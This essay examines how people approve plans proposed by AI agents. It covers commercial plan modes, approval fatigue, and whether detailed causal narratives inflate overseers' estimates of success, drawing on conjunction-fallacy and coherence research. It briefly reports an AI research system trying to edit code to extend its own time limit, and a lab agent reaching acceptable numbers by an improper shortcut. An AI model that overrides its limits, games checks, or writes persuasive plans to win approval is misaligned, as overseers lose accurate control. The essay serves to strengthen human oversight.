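# Persuasive Causal Narratives and Human Approval of AI-Proposed Plans

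## What does a person judge when approving an AI's plan?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and querying databases. Many agents write a plan, an ordered set of steps towards a stated goal, before they act. The overseer is the person who decides whether the agent may carry out the plan, and approval is the decision to let it proceed.

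The same AI plan can be presented to overseers as a bare list of steps or as a causal narrative, in which each step brings about the next, so that the final result seems to follow from the first step. A narrative's coherence is how well its parts fit together, and even a perfectly coherent narrative can be unlikely to come true. Whether overseers distinguish coherence from probability now matters in practice, because AI companies offer plan approval as a standard way to control an agent.

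### The approval procedure

A person gives the agent a goal. The agent studies the relevant files or data, usually without permission to change them, and writes a plan. The overseer approves the plan, edits it, or sends it back with comments. The agent starts work once the overseer approves.

According to Anthropic, its programming agent Claude Code has a plan mode in which it can read files and run exploratory commands, but in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user accepts the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work without routine prompts, approve it but check each edit by hand, or keep planning. The user can also edit the plan directly in a text editor. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* describes a similar process for its programming agent, Jules, in which the user can expand and read a list of steps, raise objections in a chat box, and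 click an "approve plan" button. If the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves the plan automatically, so a plan can be approved without anyone having judged it.

The practice extends beyond programming. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes how a research tool drafts a plan and waits for the user to choose "Edit plan" or "Start research". The database company Snowflake offers an agent that can alter data and tables, and its *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a read-only setting in which the agent prepares a plan for review. However, xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that its coding agent can still write to files before approval, because the restriction covers editing tools but not shell commands.

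Anthropic introduced plan mode because of a problem with an older arrangement, in which the agent asks permission for each action. People who repeatedly click "approve" stop checking closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Plan mode replaces the series of prompts with one review at the start. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this as moving oversight "from the individual step to the overall strategy", although the user can still interrupt later. However, a single decision may now cover dozens of actions, so an overseer who misjudges the plan misjudges all of them.

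In these products, a person's approval decides whether one plan goes ahead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers also train language models on human feedback. Approval can then serve as a score that shapes the plans a model writes in future.

### What reviewers look for

Little in the approval procedure requires the overseer to estimate a plan's chance of success. A course for engineers, Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, includes a sample plan for a web page where customers check their insurance claims. The plan has a list of files, three steps in order, one known risk and a set of tests, but no estimate of the chance that the work will succeed. The course does teach engineers to ask which step is the riskiest and what the change could break, which is good advice and comes close to asking how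 likely the plan is to succeed. But it teaches them to stop revising once an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry out the plan from the text alone, and a plan that is likely to fail can still be that complete.

Working developers describe similar standards. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and asked them to draw their own workflows. Many revised the plan repeatedly, sometimes with the agent's help, until it matched their intent and was detailed enough for the agent to act on. One participant said, "if the plan is right, then I assign the work." "Right" here seems to mean faithful to what the developer wanted. This is sensible to check, but a plan may meet that standard and still include a step that is unlikely to work.

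Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found a more worrying habit. When reviewing finished work, several developers assumed the agent had followed its plan, and judged the output to be as good as the plan seemed. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere. Still, it could lead reviewers to rate work highly because the plan was well written rather than because it was well executed.

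Overseers also change plans less than the procedure allows. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of a plan mode for spreadsheet agents, only 10 of 24 participants made any change to the first plan they saw, and 2 edited it directly. Participants were paying some attention, since they answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions. Those answers contained 44% of the requirements they expressed, so the planning stage evidently helped the agent find out what they wanted. It is unclear from these counts whether participants left the plans alone because the plans were good or because they looked good.

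### The chance that every step works

For example, an agent might propose six steps for moving a company's customer database to a new system over a weekend. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Each is a step probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Step probability | Chance that all steps so far succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database and test the backup | 0.95 | 0.950 |
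| 2. Set up the new database and convert the table structure | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| 3. Copy the customer records | 0.95 | 0.812 |
| 4. Compare the copy with the original and repair mismatches | 0.85 | 0.690 |
| 5. Connect the company's applications to the new database | 0.90 | 0.621 |
| 6. Test the live service and reopen it before Monday | 0.95 | 0.590 |

The last column comes from the chain rule of probability. Write S₁ for the event that step 1 succeeds, S₂ for the event that step 2 succeeds, and so on. Then

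P(S₁ and S₂ and … and S₆) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(S₆ | S₁ and … and S₅),

where the vertical bar means "given that". In words, the chance that everything works is the chance that the first step works, times the chance that the second works once the first has, and so on to the end. The result is the joint probability of the plan, here about 0.59.

The average of the six step probabilities is about 0.92. An overseer who reads down the list, finds each step likely and carries away that general impression would be far too confident. The conjunction rule shows that 0.92 cannot be right even before anyone multiplies. For any two events A and B,

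P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Two things can happen together only when each happens, so the pair is never more probable than either one alone. Judging the pair to be more probable than one of its parts is a conjunction error. In the database plan, the joint probability cannot exceed step 4's 0.85, because every other factor in the product is at most 1. Adding a seventh required step with a probability of 0.95 would lower the joint probability to about 0.56, if the other six probabilities stayed the same.

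The chain rule does not assume that the steps are independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence between them. But if someone instead supplies other figures, such as how often each type of step succeeds in general, regardless of what came before, multiplying the six figures is correct only if the steps are independent. Otherwise the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.50, if no two steps ever fail on the same weekend, to 0.85, if the other steps fail only on weekends when step 4 also fails. Even 0.85 is below the average of the six figures.

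### Reaching the goal, and the side effects

An overseer has to judge how likely it is that every step will work, whether the agent will reach the goal, and whether the side effects are acceptable. A single click on "approve" combines these judgments. Mitchell and colleagues write that the duties of an agent's user include considering the accuracy of its choices, the safety and appropriateness of its steps, and the foreseeable consequences.

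The goal and the steps can come apart in either direction. Let A be the event that all six steps succeed and G the event that the company has a working new database on Monday. Then

P(G) = P(G | A) × P(A) + P(G | not A) × P(not A).

If a complete run always achieves the goal, and the agent or an engineer can rescue half of the runs in which some step fails, P(G) is about 0.80, well above the joint probability of 0.59. Such rescues are realistic. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that can revise its plan if, after approval, a test fails or a dependency causes a conflict. But all six steps might also succeed and leave the company with a database too slow for its sales staff. If that happened in one in ten complete runs, and no failed run could be rescued, P(G) would be about 0.53, below the joint probability.

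*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a case from a biology laboratory in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method was to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted range, and the run counted as correct until the team looked at how the agent had produced them. Whether the agent succeeded depends on whether success means getting an acceptable number or using the proper method, and a person estimating the chance of success should know which is meant.

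An overseer also judges a plan's side effects, which are separate from its chance of success. Passi and Singh recount an incident with The AI Scientist, a system for automated research from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. In the database example, an agent might complete the move on schedule but leave an unprotected copy of every customer's details in a temporary folder. An overseer could think this plan almost certain to work and still reject it because of the unprotected copy alone. It can also be reasonable to approve the plan with a 0.59 chance of success if the company can easily return to the old database on Sunday night. A study that counts approvals therefore measures overseers' estimates of success only indirectly, because approval also depends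 on side effects and on how easily the plan can be reversed.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a more detailed and causally connected account of a plan raises the overseer's estimate of its chance of success, even when the true chance is unchanged.

Suppose some overseers read the six database steps as a plain list. Others read a version that connects the steps: the tested backup makes it safe to convert the tables, the converted tables let the records copy cleanly, and a clean copy leaves few mismatches to repair. Both groups are judging the same agent, database, work and definition of success. If the hypothesis is correct, readers of the connected version will on average rate success as more likely.

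The condition about the true chance matters because, outside an experiment, an agent that writes a fuller plan may also be better prepared. Park and colleagues analysed discussions among developers on Reddit, some of whom associated well-structured plans with fewer corrections later. If those developers are right, an overseer who puts more trust in a detailed plan may be responding correctly to evidence. The hypothesis concerns the part of the increase that remains when the account carries no extra information about the outcome.

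The clearest support would come from an experiment that randomly assigned overseers to one version or the other, asked them to estimate the plan's probability of success, and then ran the plan many times. Estimates would be higher for the connected version, but the success rate would be the same. Approval data could also help if connected accounts won more approvals for plans that went on to fail and the stakes and side effects were the same in both versions. A well-powered experiment that found no difference in estimates would count against the hypothesis. So would a finding that detail lowers estimates, which could happen if a fuller account draws attention to ways the plan might fail. Higher estimates would not support the hypothesis if they only reflected a real difference in success rates.

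General optimism about plans is not enough either. In a textbook passage that the website Farnam Street quotes, Max Bazerman and Don Moore attribute many late and over-budget projects to people's habit of overestimating the chance that a whole series of events will occur. Overseers who do this might give the database plan a 0.80 chance of success in both versions. That estimate would be far above the plan's joint probability of 0.59, but the narrative would have had no effect on it.

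A narrative can also affect overseers' estimates without doing harm. If they estimated a 0.45 chance of success from the plain list and 0.58 from the connected version, the hypothesis would be correct and the narrative would have brought them closer to the true value. The narrative is dangerous when it moves the estimate past the true value and over the approval threshold. Suppose a company approves a weekend migration only if it thinks the chance that every step works is at least 0.70. A narrative that raises the estimate from 0.60 to 0.75 would then lead the company to approve a plan in which some step fails about four times in ten.

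## When should detail raise confidence in a plan?

An overseer may trust a detailed plan more than a vague one. Asking how much the added detail would change an ideal reasoner's estimate of the plan's chance of success can help show whether this is a mistake. An ideal reasoner follows the rules of probability exactly. Some details are extra conditions that events must meet, and these lower the chance that everything goes as described. Others reveal a way to reach the goal that the overseer had missed, or give evidence about the planner's competence.

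### The cost of each condition

In *Burdensome Details*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the conjunction rule to predictions. Each added detail is one more thing that has to be true, so it should feel like a burden, but people tend to treat it as corroboration. He recommends asking of each part of a story, "How do we know this detail?" One of his examples is a futurist who describes a war fought with nanotechnology that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement. Yudkowsky asks how the futurist knows that it will be China. A listener who has good reasons to fear such a war might still have no reason to expect it to begin that way.

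He also suggests measuring a claim's improbability in bits, as −log₂ P, where P is its probability. A claim with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of improbability, and a claim with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. The bits can be added if each claim's probability assumes the earlier claims are true, so these two claims together have 5 bits, which is a probability of 1/32. Yudkowsky thinks people average where they should add, so that a plausible detail seems to make up for an implausible one. The six steps of the database migration have between 0.07 and 0.23 bits each. Each number looks small, but the total is 0.76 bits, which is again the joint probability of 0.59.

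### Other routes to the goal

This cost applies only to the story exactly as written. Following the plan is just one way of reaching the goal, so

P(goal) ≥ P(goal by this plan).

The same point applies to a single step. Suppose the copying step has its usual 0.95 chance of success, made up of a 0.80 chance that the supplier's migration tool works and a 0.15 chance that the tool fails but a script written by the agent works. If the other steps are unaffected, a plan to "copy the records with the supplier's tool" has only about a 0.50 chance of going exactly as described. The chance that all six steps succeed is still 0.59, because the agent can fall back on the script. Without a fallback, the plan succeeds only if the tool works, so its chance of success is about 0.50. The overseer therefore needs to know which details are commitments and which are only the agent's first idea.

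One reader of *Burdensome Details* made a similar objection on behalf of futurists, who usually mean that something like their scenario will happen. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than a general warning would. The reader admitted that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself. Another reader pointed out that, conversely, each alternative added with "or" makes an explanation more likely to be true, but listeners tend to conclude that the speaker is guessing. Similarly, a plan with several fallbacks is more likely to succeed than a plan with a single route, but it could seem less convincing because it makes a less tidy story.

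A detail can also reveal a way for an outcome to happen that the reader had not considered. Yudkowsky discusses a study in which forecasters thought a diplomatic break between the United States and the Soviet Union more likely when the description included a Soviet invasion of Poland. Different forecasters judged each version, and a reader objected that those who saw the longer one might have learned something from it. Perhaps nobody had thought of an invasion until it was mentioned, and then it seemed quite likely. Another reader replied that the two groups still could not both be right. An ideal reasoner who learns that an invasion could lead to a break also raises their estimate for a break from any cause, so that it is never lower than their estimate for an invasion followed by a break.

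For example, an overseer might give the weekend migration a 0.2 chance of success because copying the records takes three days. The overseer then reads in the plan that the agent will copy most records during the week before and only the latest changes over the weekend. The overseer could reasonably raise the estimate to 0.6, but should then give the same 0.6 to a bare list of steps that includes the early copying. Rating the version with connecting prose any higher would need some other justification.

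Another reader's example shows why it matters whether anyone can check a detail. He claimed that a very long number had a factor beginning with the digit 2, which would take years of computing to confirm. Then he gave the factor, which anyone with a computer could test in seconds. Someone who was 99% sure of the vague claim could become practically certain of the specific one. Another reader pointed out that doing the division justifies the added confidence, and that without its result the conjunction rule applies as usual. Similarly, if an agent's plan names the table whose dates will cause trouble, the overseer can open the table and look, but the name should raise confidence much less if nobody does.

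### Detail as evidence about the planner

Even details that nobody checks can be evidence. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people's sense of what is true developed to catch liars. An accuser who can give a time and a place is more likely to be honest, even though each detail makes the accusation more specific and so, taken by itself, less probable. Unchecked details are evidence of honesty only if liars find them harder to supply than honest people do.

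Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Call a plan sound if it has no serious flaw, and suppose that half of all plans are sound. Suppose also that human planners supply full detail for 80% of their sound plans and 30% of their unsound ones. Then

P(sound | detail) = (0.80 × 0.5) / (0.80 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73.

A language model can write at length about a task whether or not its plan will work. If it gives full detail for 95% of sound plans and 90% of unsound ones, the same calculation gives only 0.51. All these rates are illustrative.

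| Planner | Sound plans with full detail | Unsound plans with full detail | P(sound), given full detail | P(sound), given little detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Language model | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Detail should raise confidence in a plan only to the extent that it is more common in sound plans than in unsound ones. Full detail is 2.7 times as common in the human planners' sound plans as in their unsound ones, but only 1.06 times as common in the model's. Missing detail is still a warning sign in the model's plans, because it is twice as common in the unsound ones, but the overseer will see it in only about one plan in 13.

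An overseer with years of experience reviewing human plans could easily apply the wrong row of the table to a model's plan. If sound plans succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%, a detailed human plan has a 0.71 chance of success and a detailed plan from the model has a 0.56 chance. A company that approves any plan with a chance above 0.70 would mistakenly approve the model's plan if it gave the detail as much weight as it would in a colleague's plan. Some kinds of detail would still be informative. If 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones correctly predicted the result of a trial run on a copy of the data, a correct prediction would raise the probability that a plan is sound from 0.50 to 0.82.

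*Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2009) explains and tests a more surprising version of this inference, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out in 2003. A reliable source reports a claim only if it is true, while an unreliable one reports it half the time, whether or not it is true. Suppose the listener thinks a source has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and there are two independent claims, an unlikely one with a probability of 0.2 and a likely one with a probability of 0.9. A listener who hears only the unlikely claim should give it a probability of 0.43. A listener who hears both claims should give the pair a probability of 0.52, because the likely claim makes the source seem more trustworthy. This is consistent with the conjunction rule, since after both reports the unlikely claim by itself has a probability of 0.53, slightly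 above that of the pair.

The result depends on unreliable sources choosing their claims at random. Suppose instead that an unreliable source makes the likely claim 90% of the time, as often as a reliable one does. Hearing the likely claim is then no evidence of whether the source is reliable, and the probability that both claims are true falls to 0.41, below the 0.43 for the unlikely claim heard alone. A planner that can always add sensible remarks about backups and testing is more like this kind of source, so those remarks should not make anyone more confident about the difficult steps.

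There is little evidence that this kind of reasoning explains people's actual conjunction errors. The model predicts that adding a likely claim will make the errors more common and adding an unlikely one will make them rarer. Jarvstad and Hahn tested this on 60 students in three groups of 20. Twelve made the error with the standard pair, 12 with an added likely claim and 9 with an added unlikely claim. The differences were not significant, but the test was rather weak because the students did not rate the supposedly likely claim as clearly more likely than not. In later experiments, reported in *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2011), Jarvstad and Hahn found that people can infer a source's reliability from how likely its statements are, but the model's predictions about conjunction errors failed again.

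### Does coherence indicate truth?

Detail can also make the parts of a plan fit together better. Philosophers disagree about how to measure this coherence, and Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, describes several proposals. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the same probability by the product of the claims' separate probabilities. The result is how many times more likely the claims are to be true together than if they were independent.

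A plan can score high for coherence on either measure and still be unlikely to work. Consider a plan whose five steps all succeed if a supplier grants access, which has a 0.3 chance of happening, and all fail otherwise. It scores 1, the maximum, on the first measure and about 123 on Shogenji's. A rival plan with five independent steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, scores 0.59 on the first measure and 1 on Shogenji's. Yet the rival has a 0.59 chance of working, about twice that of the coherent plan.

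Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that adding information can raise coherence while lowering probability. In a simplified version of their argument, someone hears that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly. Adding that Tweety is a penguin makes them fit, but all three claims together cannot be more probable than the first two. Bovens and Olsson replied that the comparison should account for how the listener received the claims. If another person reports that Tweety is a penguin, that report is new evidence, and all three claims together can end up more probable than the first two were before the report.

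The philosopher C. I. Lewis had made the case for this kind of evidence in 1946, using witnesses who are individually unreliable but independently tell the same story. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.2, and each witness is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 0.43, and three independent reports raise it to 0.87. Reports are independent if, given that the claim is true or given that it is false, one witness's report does not change the chance of another's. The witnesses also need some credibility. If each is as likely to report the claim when it is false as when it is true, any number of independent, agreeing reports leaves the probability at 0.2.

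Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), use a murder story to show how easily sources can fail to be independent. One source says the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports is unimpressive if the sources have talked to each other, and equally so if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it.

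A plan from a single AI agent is like the case in which everything follows from the jacket. If the agent wrongly assumes that the new database accepts the old date format, the conversion, copying and checking steps can all fit that assumption. The overseer then has in effect one report, although the plan may read like three, and one report gave a probability of 0.43 in the example above. Agreement between a trial run, the supplier's documentation and an engineer who has done the job before would be much better evidence.

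### The impossibility result

A more coherent set of reports from independent, partly reliable sources is not always more likely to be true, even when the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that all the claims are true are held equal. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) proves this for any ranking of coherence that covers sets of any size, can compare any two of them, and depends only on the probabilities of the claims. The proof assumes that the sources are equally reliable.

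The proof needs only two sets of three claims each. Reliability here is 1 − x, where x is the chance that a source reports a claim when it is false, divided by the chance that it does so when it is true. At a reliability of 0.9, a source is ten times as likely to report a true claim as a false one, and at 0.5 it is twice as likely. If a₀ is the prior probability that no claim is false, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on, then

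P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | P(all true) at reliability 0.9 | P(all true) at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Good sources are seldom wrong twice, so the large chance that two of Y's claims are false matters little at a reliability of 0.9, but it matters more when the sources are poor. Y is therefore the more probable set at 0.9 and X at 0.5. Ranking either set as more coherent gives the wrong answer about which to believe at one of these levels, and calling them equally coherent gives the wrong answer at both. The problem does not arise for pairs of claims with the same prior probability, at least on the measures of coherence that existed when Bovens and Hartmann wrote. Olsson proved a related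 result for two witnesses who report the same claim, but he let the claim's prior probability vary.

Bovens and Hartmann would give up the assumption that any two sets of claims can be ranked by coherence. On their account, one set is more coherent than another only if, at every level of source reliability, it gains a larger share of the greatest possible boost in confidence. X and Y therefore can't be ranked. When two sets can be ranked, the greater coherence of one gives some reason to believe it, as long as the sources are independent and partly reliable.

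Other philosophers have tried to defend a looser connection between coherence and truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that greater coherence usually goes with greater probability on almost all the established measures, which would make it a fair rule of thumb. Michael Huemer rejects the standard definition of independence. Several critics would hold more factors equal, but Olsson warns that holding enough of them equal makes coherence indicate truth by definition. These are serious replies, but they offer limited reassurance to an overseer reading a plan by a single author, because the theorems already assume independent and credible sources, a case that favours coherence.

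Incoherence is easier than coherence to use in judging a plan. A plan that deletes the old database in step 2 and compares the copy with the original in step 4 cannot work as written, and the overseer can send it back without needing a theory of coherence.

### Informative plans and probable plans

People want statements to be both informative and probable, but adding detail makes a statement more informative and less probable. "The agent will move the database somehow, eventually" is almost certain to come true and gives the overseer almost no information. Information theory measures the content of a statement as −log₂ P, the same formula as Yudkowsky's burden, so the 0.76 bits that make the six-step plan less likely also measure how much information it gives the overseer. It is reasonable to prefer the fuller plan, because only a fuller plan can be checked for side effects, but it is a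 mistake to treat that preference as an estimate of the plan's chance of success.

*Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy* discusses the idea that people who make conjunction errors are correctly judging something other than probability, such as coherence or how strongly the evidence supports a claim, but argues that these accounts have odd consequences. Evidence can support one story more strongly and still leave it less probable than another. For example, a clue might raise the probability of a detailed story tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, and that of a vaguer story only from 0.5 to 0.6. The clue supports the detailed story more, but the vaguer story is still three times as likely.

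One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed that people give half marks to a prediction that is half right. If two claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the expected mark for the pair is 0.55, compared with 0.2 for the less likely claim alone. Yudkowsky criticises this kind of averaging, but it makes sense where partial success has value. A research report with five good sections out of six may be worth having, but a database migration that completes only five of its six steps may leave the company with no working database.

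Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Several readers of *Burdensome Details* noticed that when they saw "A" beside "A and B", they took "A" to mean "A and not B". If an overseer sees "copy the customer records" beside a longer plan that also compares the copy with the original, they might assume that the shorter plan skips the comparison. Giving the shorter plan a lower chance of success would then not be an error, because the overseer would be judging a plan without the check.

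## Does adding causes and steps make an outcome seem more likely?

People who see only one of the two descriptions can't read "A" as "A and not B." Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, used this design with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They are the forecasters in Yudkowsky's example about Poland. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, which breaks the conjunction rule.

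### Forecasts, motives and heart attacks

Tversky and Kahneman also gave forecasts of this kind to 245 students at the University of British Columbia. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
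| Flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The flood question is perhaps the strongest evidence. The second group gave a higher estimate than the first, even though they could count only a flood caused by a Californian earthquake, while the first group could count a flood from any cause anywhere on the continent. Tversky and Kahneman thought the oil effect was relatively small because a large fall in consumption makes people think of a price rise anyway.

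A motive can have the same effect as a cause. In another problem, 171 students read about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, who was under police investigation. They ranked four possible findings from most to least probable. One finding was that he had killed an employee, and half the students saw a version that said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. He could also have killed for revenge or in self-defence, so the version with the motive covers fewer possibilities. But 50% of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who did not. In several such problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tended to raise the judged probability of an act if it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and was not obvious beforehand.

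If plans work the same way, an explanation would impress an overseer more if they could not have supplied it themselves. Saying that the agent will finish by Monday "because the old system keeps a log of every change" might make that outcome seem much more likely, whether or not the log is useful, while "because it will work through the weekend" would add little.

Tversky and Kahneman tested the importance of the link more directly with a question about a health survey. They asked 115 students which was more probable: that Mr F., a man picked at random from the survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer, which 58% chose, is a conjunction error. Another 90 students saw a version in which the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. The chances of a heart attack and of being over 55 were the same as before, but age could no longer help explain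 the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

This resembles the comparison between a connected plan and a plain list, but it is not a perfectly clean test, because removing the link also changed the true joint probability. Suppose that 10% of the men have had a heart attack, that 80% of those men are over 55, and that 30% of all the men are over 55. The probability of a heart attack and being over 55 is then 8% when both facts concern Mr F., but only 3% when the age is Mr G.'s. It is easier to confuse 10% with 8% than with 3%, so some of the fall in errors could have come from the wider gap. The two versions of the migration plan do not differ in this way.

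### A strong link as an anchor

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation starts from the difference between two questions. One is how likely an effect is if its cause happens. The other is how likely it is that both will happen. For the Polish forecast,

P(invasion and suspension) = P(invasion) × P(suspension | invasion).

People find it more natural to judge the conditional probability, which here is the chance that relations would be suspended if there were an invasion. That chance might be quite high, since an invasion would be a good reason to suspend relations. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people anchor on this figure, so their estimate for the two events together stays too close to it. If an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 20% of the time, the probability of both would be 0.2%. Someone who started from 20% and adjusted downwards could easily stop too soon.

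Each step in the migration plan has a probability of at least 0.85, given that the earlier steps succeed. A narrative that explains why each step follows from the last keeps the reader's attention on these high probabilities. The story does not include their product, 0.59, which is the probability that every step succeeds.

Some people may have misread "an invasion and a suspension" as "a suspension if there is an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman checked for this in a version of the health survey that asked for percentages. There, 65% of 147 students made the error of giving a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. These students' average estimate for men who met both conditions was 45%. A separate group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%. The students who made the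 error were therefore not all answering that question, although some could have been.

The Polish result could have come from a minority of forecasters answering the conditional question. If 28% of the second group had answered that question with 10%, and the rest had answered 0.14%, the geometric mean would have been 0.47%. So the forecasts do not show that a typical forecaster was anchored. The two mistakes would have much the same consequence for an overseer. Someone who estimates the chance that the last step will work if the earlier ones do, and treats it as the chance that the whole plan will work, will approve too many plans.

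Another problem counts against the simpler explanation that people average the probabilities of the parts. Peter, a college runner whose best time for the mile that season is 4 minutes 6 seconds, is about to race. Of 96 Stanford students, 48% thought the combination of a second half under 1:55 and a mile under 4 minutes was more likely than either of those results. Averaging can't produce this answer, because an average is never higher than all the numbers that go into it. The two results do fit together well, however, since a fast second half would explain how he could break 4 minutes.

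People seem less prone to judging a combination more probable than one of its parts when the parts clash. Tversky and Kahneman described a dull accountant called Bill, and people thought it quite likely that he was bored by music. But they judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either part alone. An overseer might likewise be alert to steps that clash and much less alert to steps that fit together but are unlikely to all succeed.

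### Judging one plan at a time

An overseer who reads a single plan is like one of the Istanbul forecasters, who saw a detailed description but not the simpler one that would expose an inconsistency. Tversky and Kahneman argued that testing separate groups may give a more realistic view of everyday reasoning, because a doctor or an entrepreneur usually concentrates on one important event and has nothing to prompt a comparison. When people judge both descriptions together, some wordings help many of them notice that one event includes the other, but an overseer shown only one plan doesn't get that help.

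Knowing about the problem is not enough to correct it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Conjunction Fallacy* pointed out that a forecaster who suspects that detail has influenced them still has only one estimate. They do not know what they would have said about the shorter description, and even if they did, they would not know which estimate was closer to the truth. An overseer who resolves to be "more sceptical of detailed plans" has the same difficulty, and might mark down a plan whose details deserve trust.

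We can infer little from the forecasts about how large the effect would be for plans. The estimate for Poland more than tripled, but it rose by only a third of a percentage point, and a plan's 0.59 chance of success cannot triple. The researchers also designed their problems to provoke errors, and they warn that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common the errors are. However, conjunction errors are only the most visible form of overestimation. If a narrative raised an overseer's estimate for the migration from 0.60 to 0.75, the estimate would be too high but still below the lowest step probability of 0.85, so no one could detect the error by comparing the estimates.

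The invasion of Poland was also an extra event, whereas the connected account of the migration contains the same six steps as the list. The forecasts are therefore closest to the case where an agent adds another required step and the overseer becomes more confident. They support the hypothesis about connecting prose less directly, by suggesting that people judge the links between events and let those judgments affect how likely they think the whole sequence is.

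### Longer chains, and lists of possibilities

Most of these problems have only two parts. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) studied longer series by asking people to choose between a gamble that depended on a single event and one that depended on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they kept their estimates for the compound event too close to the probability of its components. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

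Either error can make people overconfident about a plan with many steps. If a plan has seven steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, all seven succeed with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and at least one fails with probability of about 0.52. An estimate of success that stays too close to 0.9 is too high, and an estimate of failure that stays too close to 0.1 is too low, so asking "what is the chance that this plan fails?" would not by itself remove the bias. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about scenarios, which favour an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

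Bar-Hillel's gambles paid out on series of events with no connecting story, so the results suggest general optimism about multi-step plans rather than an effect of narrative. The bias could still cause larger errors as plans get longer. If an overseer's estimate of success stays near 0.9 while an agent adds steps that each have a 0.9 chance of succeeding, the gap between the estimate and the joint probability grows with every step.

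Detail can also list different ways for something to happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than its alternative B is

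P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking an event's description into the possibilities it includes tends to make the event seem more likely. It can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make some possibilities more prominent. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the chances of cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

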